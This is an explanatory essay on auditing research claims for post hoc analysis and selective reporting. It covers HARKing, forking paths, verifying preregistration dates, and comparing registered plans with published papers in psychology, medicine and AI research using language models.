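# Auditing research claims for post hoc analysis and selective evidence, with application to interpretability circuits

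## What makes a result preregistered or post hoc, and how much does it matter?

An analysis is post hoc if the researcher chose any part of it after seeing the data or the results, including the hypothesis, the measure, the observations to leave out or the statistical test. In a planned test, the researcher makes all these choices beforehand. Both are ordinary parts of research, but when a paper presents a post hoc finding as a planned test, readers take the evidence to be stronger than it is, and little in the paper would correct them. Auditing a claim means checking, as an outsider, when the researchers made their choices, what they left out, and how far the conclusion depends on the timing and the omissions.

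Psychologists and medical researchers developed most of the methods for auditing claims for post hoc analysis and selective evidence, after other teams repeated well-known experiments and failed to get the same results. The same problems occur in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its output. An interpretability researcher may claim that a small set of a network's components, called a circuit, carries out a task and contains nothing superfluous. Someone chose the task, the example inputs and the measure of success behind that claim, possibly after seeing which ones worked.

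In exploratory research, researchers look through data, notice a pattern and propose a hypothesis to explain it. In confirmatory research, they test a hypothesis they already hold. *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* grants that science needs both, but objects when researchers explore first, write a hypothesis to match, and leave that order out of the paper. In *The preregistration revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) call confirmatory work prediction and exploratory work postdiction. They attribute much of the confusion between the two to ordinary biases such as hindsight bias, which makes people think they expected a result all along.

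The undisclosed version is called HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", a name Norbert Kerr introduced in *HARKing* (1998). A researcher HARKs by presenting a hypothesis suggested by the results as though it came before them. FORRT's *HARKing* gives the example of a researcher who analyses several subgroups, finds an effect in one, and writes an introduction with a hypothesis about that subgroup. Outcome switching is similar, but the researcher changes the measure and may keep the same hypothesis. For example, a team plans to judge a treatment by survival but reports a symptom score instead because that score came out significant. *Designing, conducting, and reporting reproducible animal experiments* distinguishes this from selective outcome reporting, in which researchers report only the favourable measures without replacing any.

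Preregistration is the usual remedy. The researcher makes a dated, unalterable record of hypotheses, measures and analyses before anyone could know the results. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* adds two conditions that people tend to forget, which are that others can find the record and that the researcher reports every analysis in it. In a registered report, journal reviewers also assess the plan, and the journal agrees to publish the findings whatever they turn out to be, which removes the incentive to find something. *Cortex* became the first journal to accept such articles in 2013, according to *Null and Noteworthy*, a neuroscience newsletter from The Transmitter. Of 92 published brain-recording studies with registered plans, 15 followed them fully, so an audit still has to check the paper against its registration.

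### What hidden choices cost

The standard significance test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the effect did not exist. By convention, a result with a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. A researcher who tests once for a single non-existent effect, using a method fixed in advance, therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive.

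If the researcher runs twenty such tests, all independent, on effects that don't exist, each test has a 95% chance of correctly coming out non-significant. The chance that all twenty do is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one significant result is about 64%. With fourteen tests, the chance is already above one half. If the paper reports only the significant test, readers see a single p-value below 0.05 and can't distinguish it from the result of a planned test. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests corrects for this. At 0.0025 per test, the chance of any false positive among the twenty falls to just under 5%. Applying this correction requires knowing how many tests were run.

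Few people test twenty separate hypotheses and report only one, but flexibility in testing a single hypothesis can also produce false positives. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) showed this in *False-Positive Psychology* by simulating four small choices left open to an experimenter, which they called researcher degrees of freedom. The baseline experiment had two conditions with 20 observations each. They drew all observations at random from the same normal distribution, so there was no real effect. They ran a set of analyses on each of 15,000 such samples and counted a false positive whenever at least one analysis was significant.

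| What the experimenter may do | False positives at p < 0.05 | At p < 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two correlated measures and their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Add 10 observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Control for gender, or test whether it interacts with the treatment | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Run three conditions, then report any pair or the trend across all | 12.6% | 2.8% |
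| Choose the measure and add observations | 14.4% | 3.3% |
| Choose the measure, add observations and use gender | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four | 60.7% | 21.5% |

None of these liberties looks like misconduct, and none does great harm alone. The choice of measure involves three tests, which would give a false positive rate of about 14% if they were independent, but the measures overlap, so the rate is 9.5%. Together, the four liberties make a false positive more likely than a correct negative. A stricter threshold only partly helps, since an experimenter who takes all four still gets a false positive about one time in five at the 1% level. Deciding when to stop is worse than it sounds, because someone who starts with 10 observations per condition and tests again after every further one, up to 50, finds a non-existent effect 22% of the time. In a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, about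 70% of behavioural scientists admitted letting interim results decide when they stopped.

The 61% is the chance of a false positive for a researcher who studies an effect that does not exist and uses all four liberties to the full. *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (Replication Index, 2022) reports that many articles have quoted the simulation as a sign that a large share of published psychology is false. The simulation cannot support that conclusion, because the share of published findings that are false also depends on how often researchers study non-existent effects, how often they detect real ones, and how many liberties they actually take. A simulation of random numbers cannot measure any of these.

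Simmons and colleagues then demonstrated this with a real experiment. They reported that 20 undergraduates had listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. According to their birth dates, those who heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, after controlling for father's age (p = 0.040). The report contained no false statements, but it left out much of what the researchers had done. They had tested 34 students, some of whom heard a third song that was dropped from the report. They had checked the significance level after about every ten participants, with no rule for when to stop. Besides father's age, they had asked ten other questions, including mother's age, political orientation and the square root of 100, any of which could have served as a control or a measure. Without the control for father's age, the difference shrank and the p-value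 rose to 0.33.

### One analysis is enough to mislead

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that this sort of criticism still stands when researchers reply, as they often truthfully do, that they did only one analysis.

A p-value compares the observed result with the results that imagined repetitions of the study would produce if there were no effect. The comparison is valid only if the researcher would have analysed each of those imagined datasets in the same way. Let T be the test, y the data, and φ all the analysis choices, such as whom to exclude, what to control for, and which subgroup to look at. A preregistered analysis fixes φ in advance, so the test is T(y; φ). A researcher who fishes computes the test under many versions of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken describe a less obvious case, in which the researcher computes only one test but chooses it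 after seeing the data. The test is then T(y; φ(y)), and with other data it would have been a different test.

Choosing a test after seeing the data can nearly double the false positive rate, even when the researcher runs only one test. Suppose an effect exists in neither men nor women. The researcher plots the results, sees a larger difference among the men, and tests only the men at the 5% level. Had the women shown the larger difference, the researcher would have tested them instead. If the two groups are equal in size and similar in spread, the single test is significant exactly when at least one of the two possible tests would have been. The probability of that is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, which is the same error rate as running both tests and keeping the better one.

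Real studies offer many more than two paths. Gelman and Loken imagine a researcher who believes that Democrats do better at a mathematics problem about health care and Republicans at one about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher can also include or exclude independents. "There is a one-to-many mapping from scientific to statistical hypotheses", they write, and the scientific hypothesis is the one researchers remember having held all along.

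One of Gelman and Loken's published cases is a paper that linked men's upper-body strength to their views on economic redistribution. The paper reported no overall association in the predicted direction, but it did report one that varied with socioeconomic status. In the American sample, even that association was not significant until the researchers removed two items from the attitude scale because these correlated poorly with the rest. Gelman and Loken grant that such decisions may make perfect sense, but object that they depended on the data. They say the same of Daryl Bem's work, which claimed evidence for extrasensory perception when students guessed the positions of erotic pictures slightly better than chance. Bem protested that he had stated the hypothesis beforehand. Gelman and Loken believe him, but point out that if the students had done significantly worse than chance, the theory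 could have explained that too, by saying that arousal interfered with precognition.

An auditor's first counterfactual question is whether the researchers would have run the same analysis if the data had come out differently. Asking only whether they ran other analyses is not enough, because researchers who ran only one can still have a misleading p-value. A sufficiently exact plan made in advance settles the question. Without one, how much this matters depends on the setting. Gelman and Loken say that multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large real differences, large samples and precise measurements, but most of the papers they criticise had none of these.

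### Does timing matter to the evidence?

All of this concerns the p-value. An older and harder question is whether data support a hypothesis any less because somebody thought of it after seeing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces this question to the nineteenth century, when William Whewell held that a theory cannot correctly predict a surprising result by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such coincidences impress "the ignorant vulgar". In 1921 John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary".

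Keynes had a good argument that whether a hypothesis fits a body of data doesn't depend on when someone thought of it. Hypotheses proposed before seeing the data are often better supported, but only because people usually have some other reason for proposing them. That reason adds the support, so a mere guess is no better supported for having been made early.

Data can support a hypothesis that was built to fit them. Keynes's side is plainly right about this, against the most extreme opposing view, held by some philosophers, that such data give no support at all. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics who does not oppose planned tests, has a counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. If someone computes the mean of a class's SAT scores and then hypothesizes that this is the class's mean score, the hypothesis comes entirely from the data, and the data establish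 it beyond sensible doubt.

Mayo judges a test by its severity, which is how likely a hypothesis would be to fail the test if it were false. The class mean passes a very severe test, because a wrong figure would not fit the scores. She contrasts it with a study of infants that compared many early experiences (nursing, weaning, toilet training) with later traits such as nail biting and adjustment at school, and found several high correlations. A hypothesis about one of those correlations also fits the data, but a search that wide would probably have found some high correlation even if no early experience affected any trait, so the fit is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Critics have objected that Mayo applies severity to the hypothesis in the first example and to the whole search procedure in the second; she replies that both uses rest on the same idea. Either way, her criterion makes the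 timing of a hypothesis matter only as far as it affects the chance of being misled.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. A theory that follows every irregularity in the data will fit the noise along with the pattern and predict new data badly. They imagine two scientists. Penny forms her theory on part of the data and then predicts the rest very accurately, while Annie has all the data before she begins. Whether Penny's theory is more trustworthy depends on what else one knows. Statisticians can score a model by how well it fits (the logarithm of the probability it gives the data at its best setting) minus the number of its adjustable parameters. If one has both theories and can compute their scores, it makes no difference which data each scientist had when she formed her theory.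 If one does not know the theories or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is a reason to think that she did not overfit. Hitchcock and Sober therefore find accommodation (building a theory to fit data already in hand) defective only when the methods behind it fail to guard against overfitting.

Most philosophers who still defend the value of prediction treat successful prediction as a sign of some other virtue in the hypothesis. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén 2025) explains that a hypothesis is now said to predict data if it fits them without having been built to, even if the data were known first. Many count the anomaly in Mercury's orbit as a prediction of general relativity, although astronomers knew of it long before the theory, because Einstein seems not to have used it in constructing the theory. Preregistration lets outsiders check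 whether the data could have shaped a hypothesis, since they cannot have done so if the hypothesis was on record before they existed. The psychologist Daniël Lakens accordingly holds that preregistration is valuable because it lets other people judge how severe the test was. How well they can judge this depends on how exact the plan is, and *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* holds that the value of a registered claim depends on how specific and falsifiable it is, for instance whether it predicts a range for the size of an effect.

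For auditing, this seems the right reply to Keynes. His argument holds for a reader who can see the whole relation between hypothesis and evidence, including every test the researchers might have reported, but readers of papers almost never can.

Mark Rubin's *The Costs of HARKing* argues that the harms Kerr listed are misconceived, belong to other practices, lack evidence, or are stated without accounting for the protection that peer review and open data provide. HARKing is commonly compared to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn wall, paints targets around the holes and claims to be a good shot. Rubin supposes that someone secretly proposes, after the shots are fired, that the shooter is a good shot who cannot adjust for wind. One can still work out from this hypothesis where a bullet should land in a wind, compare that with where it did land, and raise or lower one's confidence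 accordingly, regardless of when the hypothesis was proposed. Rubin would still want a further test on windy and calm days.

The wind example works because a reader can check independently whether it was windy. It works less well if the shooter had twenty excuses ready and the reader hears only one. Simmons and colleagues had already rejected open data as a defence. They argued that few readers will download a dataset and reanalyse it to find out how much a result depends on father's age, and that a journal that lets authors leave a condition out of the paper will presumably let them leave it out of the data file. Rubin is stricter about individual cases than his general verdict suggests. In earlier work he concluded that it is never acceptable to construct a hypothesis from the results and present it as prior, but always acceptable to take one word for word from the published literature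 after the results are in.

Another objection is that preregistration does not improve weak theories. Aba Szollosi and colleagues argued in 2020 that what a statistical test can reveal about a theory depends on how closely the statistical model follows from the theory, and that fixing the test in advance does not bring the two any closer. A vague prediction from a vague theory is still vague after it is registered. Systems that claim to read criminality from photographs of faces, which Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues discuss in *Rigor in AI* (2025), are an extreme case. Flawless statistics do little for such work because the assumption that looks reveal character is baseless, and a registered plan would do no more. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* gives the usual reply, that writing a plan forces researchers to think harder about causes and about the right analysis. Szollosi and colleagues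 see little reason to expect that. The objection seems sound, but it counts only against those who expected preregistration to improve theories.

Part of the disagreement comes from conflating predictions with analysis plans. Ledgerwood (2018), in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, points out that registering a prediction makes a theory falsifiable, while registering an analysis plan controls the false positive rate. A researcher can do either without the other. Bem had a prediction but, on Gelman and Loken's account, no fixed analysis. A team with no theory can still fix its analysis in advance and report an accurate error rate. An auditor should therefore check whether a registration contains a prediction, an analysis plan, or both.

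Registration is not evidence that the data are genuine. Publicly predicting a result even has a small drawback, because it gives researchers a motive to doctor the data to match. Researchers who fit a hypothesis to existing data have no such motive, since adjusting the hypothesis is easier. Dellsén concludes that data used this way are more likely to be accurate, other things being equal, and he considers this compatible with the advantages of prediction.

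### Post hoc, fragile and false

The Beatles result was post hoc, fragile (a small, defensible adjustment to the analysis changed the conclusion), and false. Any of these can occur without the others, though cases like this one encourage people to treat them as one problem.

A claim can be post hoc and still be well supported. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Colin Howson's example of an urn with an unknown proportion of black tickets. Suppose someone draws 10,000 tickets with replacement, finds that 60% are black, and only then proposes that the true proportion is within two percentage points of 60%. The hypothesis comes straight from the data, but it is almost certainly true, and leaving out a thousand draws at random would hardly change it.

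Suppose a drug works modestly, and a team tests it on forty patients exactly as registered. The p-value is 0.04, but it would be 0.07 without one patient who recovered unusually fast. The finding is fragile, even though the team chose nothing after the fact and the drug does work. If an auditor reported only that the result loses significance when one patient is left out, the report would be correct, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the drug is useless.

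A planned result that holds up under different analyses can still be false. Philosophers have pointed out that Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy successfully predicted new facts. In a more ordinary case, a team registers a plan to weigh five thousand people before and after a diet and follows it exactly, but the replacement scale used for the second weighing reads two kilos light. The people have lost no weight, yet every reasonable analysis of the figures shows a loss, and the team won't find the error until somebody tests the scale.

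## How can an auditor establish that the plan came before the results?

To establish that the plan came before the results, an auditor has to find several dates and put them in order. A researcher's statement that the study was preregistered isn't enough, and neither is a link to a registry.

The auditor should first open the plan on the registry itself, because a copy attached to the paper may differ from the registered one, and then read its full version history. Each hypothesis or measure should be dated from the first frozen or public version that contains it. If a team registers a plan in January and adds its main measure in June, the January date does not cover that measure.

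The auditor next needs the dates of data collection and data access. Methods sections often give the collection dates, and ethics approvals, recruitment records and timestamps in the raw data can confirm them. The access date is needed separately because researchers may collect data long before they can learn anything from them. In a blinded drug trial, a team may take measurements for two years without knowing who received the drug, so an analysis plan fixed in the second year can still precede any knowledge of the result. For a public dataset, which may be decades old, the relevant date is when this team first opened it.

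Suppose a team downloads survey data on 2 February, registers a plan on 10 March and posts its paper on 1 June. The plan is almost three months older than the paper, but this proves little because the team had the data for five weeks before registering, long enough to try every analysis in the plan. Since the dates don't show whether anyone did, the auditor should conclude that the order of plan and results is unproven.

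In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the AI models tested in academic papers lag behind the best ones available. They registered their protocol on OSF, a public research registry, and say its timestamp precedes their deposit on the preprint server arXiv. That places the plan before the preprint, but not necessarily before the results. Their data came from the March 2026 snapshot of OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research papers, so an auditor also needs the date when they first extracted results from it, including from the 600 papers in their development set. Asking for this date implies no misconduct. They write that they committed to their tests "before looking at the data", and they disclose many deviations from the protocol, some of them unflattering.

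The date of the first calculation matters more for some of the researchers' findings than for others. Most papers do not state when the model was tested, so the registered rule generally assumes that testing took place 180 days before publication. On that assumption, the median paper tests a model 10.45 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores. The gap is 14.84 points if no delay is assumed and 3.83 if the delay is 365 days, so a reader would want to know whether the researchers chose 180 days before they first calculated the gap. The date hardly matters for their test of whether the gap is above zero, which they concede was almost certain to succeed with more than 12,000 papers.

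### What each kind of timestamp proves

Registries differ in what they freeze and what they show to outsiders.

| Registry | How an entry works | What its date proves |
|---|---|---|
| ClinicalTrials.gov | Sponsors can edit the entry, and the site keeps earlier versions public | When the site received and posted each version; the sponsor supplies the trial's start date |
| OSF | Authors freeze a copy of the plan, which they may keep under embargo for a limited time | When they froze that copy; an ordinary OSF project page stays editable and proves much less |
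| AsPredicted | Authors complete a short form, which they cannot edit once they have all approved it, and which stays private until they release it | When they completed that form, but not how many others they hold in private |

ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry of medical studies, accepts trials that have already started, so an entry there is not necessarily a preregistration. US law gives sponsors of the trials it covers until 21 days after the first patient enrols to register. On all three registries, the timestamp shows when the plan was submitted, but not when the data were collected. AsPredicted's form first asks whether data already exist, but the answer is self-reported.

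Researchers can commit to a plan while keeping it secret by using a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing even a comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given string. The team publishes the string first and the plan later, and anyone can then recompute the hash to check that the plan has not changed. Gringras and Salahshoor use SHA-256 hashes to identify their extraction prompts and their frozen benchmark data.

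A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since the hash became public. The hash contains no date, so if it first appears in the finished paper, it cannot show that the plan is older than the paper. A team could also publish the hashes of twenty plans and reveal only one of the plans.

Dates in Git, the system most programmers use to record successive versions of their code, cannot alone establish when a plan was written. Git dates each saved version, called a commit, from the user's own computer, and the user can set that date to anything. The commit's identifier is a hash of its contents, its date and the previous commit's identifier, so changing an old commit changes every later identifier. Anyone who already holds a copy can detect the change, but if nobody does, one person can rebuild the whole history with false dates. Tags, which are names attached to particular commits,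 have the same weakness because the user can create or move them afterwards. A cryptographic signature on a tag shows who signed it but does not independently establish when.

A date from a third party with no stake in the result is stronger evidence than one the researchers recorded themselves. It might come from a registry, a hosting service's log of when it received the commits, a web archive's capture of the page, or a timestamping service that signs a hash of the plan together with the time. These dates show only that the plan existed by a certain time, so the auditor still has to date the results.

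### Ways round the check

In *How to Crack Pre-registration* (2018), the psychologist Yuki Yamada described how a researcher could finish a study, look at the results and then register a matching plan while pretending the study hadn't begun. He called this PARKing, for "preregistering after the results are known". The registry's timestamp is genuine, but the researcher misstates when the data were collected. An auditor can check that date against records that somebody else keeps, such as a recruitment platform's logs, payments to participants or a model provider's bills. If the researchers hold the only records, no check can establish when the data were collected. A registered report makes PARKing harder because reviewers often ask for changes to the design, and data already collected won't fit the changed design.

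Researchers can also register several plans and cite only the one that matches their results. An auditor can check for this by searching the registries for the researchers' other plans on the same question. An embargoed OSF plan will eventually appear in such a search, but an AsPredicted plan may stay private indefinitely, and outsiders cannot count the private ones.

Unreported pilots are harder to judge because piloting is often good practice. With human participants, a hidden pilot leaves the main test's false positive rate at 5% if the researchers fix one analysis and run it once on new people, without the pilot data. A chance result in the pilot doesn't make another one more likely. The rate rises if they add the pilot data to the final sample, or repeat the "main" study until it succeeds and call the failures pilots. An auditor can ask how many pilots there were and what varied between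 them, then compare the answer with ethics files, code history and spending. The auditor can't check for a pilot that left no outside record.

The last case is a plan written after the data became public. Some archives release data only on application, and their approval dates show when a team got access. The team's earlier papers, theses and talks may show that its members already knew the dataset. If anyone can download the file anonymously, nothing can prove that the team had not looked at it before writing the plan. Researchers can avoid this problem by registering the plan before the next wave of a survey is released, or by having a custodian hold back part of the data until they register.

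### When a full pilot takes minutes

In AI research, an auditor will often find no registration. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) observe in *Reproducibility* that the field's publication venues do not require one, although NeurIPS, a leading conference, hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021. A missing registration is therefore not a sign that anything is wrong.

A registration's date is weaker evidence that the plan came first in AI research than in psychology, because an AI experimenter can run the entire study before registering it, in minutes and for very little money. Rerunning the study after registration may also add almost no new chance variation. If the researcher sets the model's temperature (the randomness of its output) to zero, the same prompts on the same model give nearly the same answers, so the pilot has effectively already produced the result.

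Vaccaro's position paper, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), argues that preregistration is especially necessary for studies that treat language models as participants and give them economic games, moral dilemmas or cognitive tasks. She showed how much freedom the experimenter has by running 2,430 versions of a test for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. She varied the model, the system prompt, the question, the distance of the anchor, how the anchor was delivered, and the treatment of outliers. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agree and report a consistent effect across model families, and the report would be accurate for those three models.

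Vaccaro's template requires exact model versions, word-for-word prompts and rules for handling refusals and malformed answers. Researchers must disclose how many prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. They must also attest that data collection has not begun. They may plan in stages if they fix the rules beforehand, for example to switch to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%.

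Vaccaro answers six objections, two of which concern dating the plan. John Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration works because traditional experiments are expensive, and that when a run costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that cheap runs make an undisclosed search easy, and that preregistration restores the friction that cost used to provide. She is right about the danger, but a registration adds friction only after the researcher files it, so searching before then remains just as easy.

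Her reply therefore depends on her answer to the second objection, that a researcher can explore widely and then register only the version that worked. She relies on researchers disclosing their pilots, and concedes that dishonest ones can lie. Disclosure should still help with the many who would otherwise not mention their pilots, and it gives an auditor a specific statement to check against raw outputs and bills.

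Vaccaro disagrees with machine-learning researchers who think open code is enough because anyone can rerun an AI experiment. She argues that rerunning the final version reproduces its numbers but doesn't reveal the earlier versions. Another objection is that any single registered version is arbitrary, and she replies that researchers can register a set of models and prompts, with a rule for combining the results. The last two objections are that preregistration favours significance tests and discourages chance discoveries. She replies that a plan can specify estimates or predictions instead, and that researchers can still report surprises if they label them as exploratory.

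### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

A researcher cannot pilot an analysis on an unreleased model. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, use this fact to design a protocol for studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to classify texts. The researcher settles the prompts, settings and analysis on current models, then registers them with a rule for which future models qualify. The rule must be exact enough that a stranger could apply it to any new release. The researcher then runs the main analysis on the first qualifying model released after registration.

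This makes the dates easy to check. Unless researchers have early access to a model, they can't have results before its public release, and they don't control the release date. Thomas and colleagues registered their own study on 25 March 2026, and the first qualifying model, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out on 31 March.

Thomas and colleagues also tested whether the protocol stops p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired result. They used two tasks in which any effect had to be false. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, was written by AI. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of consecutive daily food diaries and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. They counted a hack when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the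 second day in at least 53% of pairs. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies, 14 released before the registration and six after.

For each hack, they checked whether the same combination also succeeded on the next model. It failed in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%). In the preregistered step, six of the seven combinations that had worked on the last model before registration failed on Grok 4.20. When they simulated a researcher who strategically registers the most promising combination, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks.

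These percentages need a baseline, which an auditor can calculate from the published results. In the diary task, about 24% of all usable combinations of model, prompt and settings reached 53%. A combination picked at random would fail about 76% of the time, slightly more often than those that had already succeeded once. Guessing by coin toss on 100 pairs would get at least 53 right about 31% of the time, and Thomas and colleagues put statistical significance at 59%, which only two of the 44 hacks reach. Most of these hacks look like chance fluctuations, which would tend to disappear on any new model. In the review task, only about 12% of all combinations reached the threshold, but 26% of those that had reached it did so again on the next model. Choosing a prompt because it worked on an old model roughly doubled its chance of working on the new one, so a search made before registration can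 still bias a result obtained afterward.

Private registrations would weaken the protection further. If each hack has an independent 27% chance of surviving, a researcher who secretly registers three has a 61% chance that at least one survives. Thomas and colleagues reply that this problem affects all preregistration, that AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate entries, and that OSF eventually makes its entries public. These safeguards would still miss plans that are worded differently enough and kept private on AsPredicted.

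Waiting for a newer model without registering a plan would not work. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one of the 11 combinations, and a researcher who was free to try them all would find it. The protocol adds little delay, since the median wait for a new model was about ten days. When Thomas and colleagues built real effects into the diary data, measurements on the next model detected them about as often as repeat measurements on the same model did. But the protocol can't show that a plan came before the results when the study is about a particular model that is already public, because results from its successor would answer a different question.

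## Does the paper report what the plan promised?

An auditor who has a plan that predates the results can compare it with the paper, decision by decision. This takes two passes, one through the plan to find what the researchers left out of the paper and one through the paper to find what they added. The table makes this comparison for an invented study of whether a sleep app reduces students' anxiety.

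| Item | Plan | Paper | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The app reduces anxiety | The app reduces anxiety, above all in first-year students | Kept, with one hypothesis added |
| Primary outcome | Anxiety score after eight weeks | Anxiety score after four weeks | Changed, undisclosed |
| Secondary outcome | Hours of sleep | No mention | Omitted |
| Sample size and stopping rule | Stop at 200 students | 207 students; a footnote explains that seven signed up late | Changed, disclosed |
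| Exclusions | Students who fail an attention check | The same, plus students who opened the app fewer than three times | Added |
| Model | "Regression with suitable controls" | Regression controlling for age and earlier anxiety | Too vague to judge |
| Inference rule | Two-sided test at 0.05 | One-sided test at 0.05 | Changed, undisclosed |

The added exclusion could produce an effect where there is none, because the students who gave up on the app may be the ones it didn't help. The switch to a one-sided test is easy to overlook because the threshold is the same in both documents. A one-sided test counts only effects in the predicted direction, which halves the p-value when the effect goes that way, so a result that misses the threshold at 0.08 under the registered test passes at 0.04.

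The auditor gives the model a separate mark because almost any regression would fit the plan. If the auditor counted it as a kept promise, a team could get a clean record by promising very little.

Before marking a change as undisclosed, the auditor should look in the notes and the supplement as well as the main text. The auditor also has to work out which differences are real changes and which are only different names for the same thing. For example, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, found papers that measured "racial bias" where the plan had "racial prejudice", and others where a "one-sample" test had become a "paired" one.

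### How often papers depart from their plans

Claesen and colleagues examined all 23 articles that *Psychological Science* published with a Preregistered badge between February 2015 and November 2017. Authors earned the badge by declaring that a plan was permanently available online, and nobody reviewed the plans. The articles had 38 plans in total. For four, the auditors could not tell which document was final or could not find the plan where the paper said it was. Another seven lacked basics such as a sample size or an analysis. Two raters compared the remaining 27 with the published studies on six items: hypotheses, variables, sample size, exclusions, procedure and analysis.

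Two of the 27 studies followed the plan on every item, and one more disclosed all its deviations. The other 24 each had at least one deviation that the paper did not fully disclose. These deviations were most common in the analysis (13 studies) and the exclusions (12). Twelve studies used an exclusion rule that was not in the plan, and eight did not mention a rule that was. Differences in sample size were usually small.

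The auditors also made mistakes. Claesen and colleagues sent their verdicts to the researchers they had audited and changed 14 of 162 in response to the replies, 11 of them from an undisclosed deviation to no deviation. In some cases they had misread the plan or its stopping rule. In others the two sides still disagreed, mostly about whether having a few more participants than planned counts as a deviation. Several researchers also said they had not mentioned removing duplicate IP addresses because it is standard practice. An auditor should therefore show the researchers the comparison before publishing it.

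Papers often depart from their registered hypotheses, the part of a plan that readers would least expect to change. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* (van den Akker et al., 2023) compared 459 preregistrations with the resulting articles. It found that 52% of studies omitted a registered hypothesis, 57% added one, and 18% changed the direction of one. Only 60% of studies did any of these, so most of those that added a hypothesis must also have dropped one. Some of these changes may come from teams splitting, merging or rephrasing their predictions until they no longer match the originals.

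The highest figure comes from meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. Sandoval-Lentisco, Tortajada and colleagues (2025), in *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses*, found that 382 of the 1,403 psychology meta-analyses published in 2021 had a working preregistration. They drew 100 of these at random and checked 23 decisions in each, taken mostly from a standard checklist for such protocols. All 100 deviated from their preregistered plans. The median number of deviations was nine, and the median number undisclosed was eight. One team planned to look for publication bias (the tendency of journals to print positive results) with three methods, but dropped one and used another that was not in the protocol.

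These results don't show that meta-analysts are less careful than the experimenters in the badge study, because the two studies treated vague plans differently. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues counted an addition whenever the article specified a decision the protocol had left out, and the median protocol covered only 13 of the 23 decisions. Claesen and colleagues generally gave a study the benefit of the doubt if its paper was merely more exact than its plan, which they admit was unfair to teams with precise plans. An auditor can avoid both penalising and excusing vagueness by reporting "too vague to judge" as a separate count.

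Two smaller audits had similar results, though each is weak evidence on its own. In *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals*, Poole, Linden and colleagues (2024) searched six journals and found 192 preregistered papers from 2011 to 2022, about 2% of those journals' output. They report that 28% of the 14 papers they assessed in detail, or four papers, either kept to the analysis plan or disclosed every deviation. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 12% to 55%. They excluded another 14 of the 31 papers they sampled because the registrations had too little detail for a comparison.

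In the thesis *False-Positive Social Psychology*, Cheng found that 19 of 32 recent preregistered papers from a major psychology journal deviated from their plans, then simulated how deviations of that general kind affect the false positive rate. Running more tests, or more varied ones, raised the rate most. The worst case tripled it, which would turn the usual 5% into 15%. That is serious, but well below the 61% that Simmons and colleagues got for an experimenter with four kinds of flexibility and no plan.

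### Outcome switching in clinical trials

Medicine has much more evidence, because medical journals began requiring trials to register in 2005. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (TARG Meta-Research Group, 2023) pooled 89 audits covering almost 7,000 studies, nearly all medical. It estimated that between 29% and 37% of studies have a discrepancy in a primary outcome, the main measure by which a trial is meant to be judged, and between 50% and 75% have one in a secondary outcome. C. W. Jones and colleagues reviewed 27 audits in 2015 and found that, in the median audit, 31% of studies had a primary outcome discrepancy.

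One of the group's examples is a trial of focused ultrasound on the brain as a treatment for tremor. The registered primary outcome was the severity of complications, and the effect on tremor was secondary, with follow-up to about twelve months. The published paper gave the primary outcome as improvement in hand tremor at three months, so the trial's main question had changed from whether the procedure was safe to whether it worked.

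The range of 29% to 37% is for the average and is a poor guide to any one field. The group calculated that a new audit of similar literature could find anything from 10% to 68%, and it could not explain the spread by discipline, year or the type of document compared. It had wanted to count undisclosed discrepancies from plans that predated the study, but 57 of the 89 audits did not report how many studies had disclosed their changes, and 35 did not report which version of the registry entry they had used. In the audits that did check for disclosure, between 4% and 19% of the studies with a discrepancy disclosed one.

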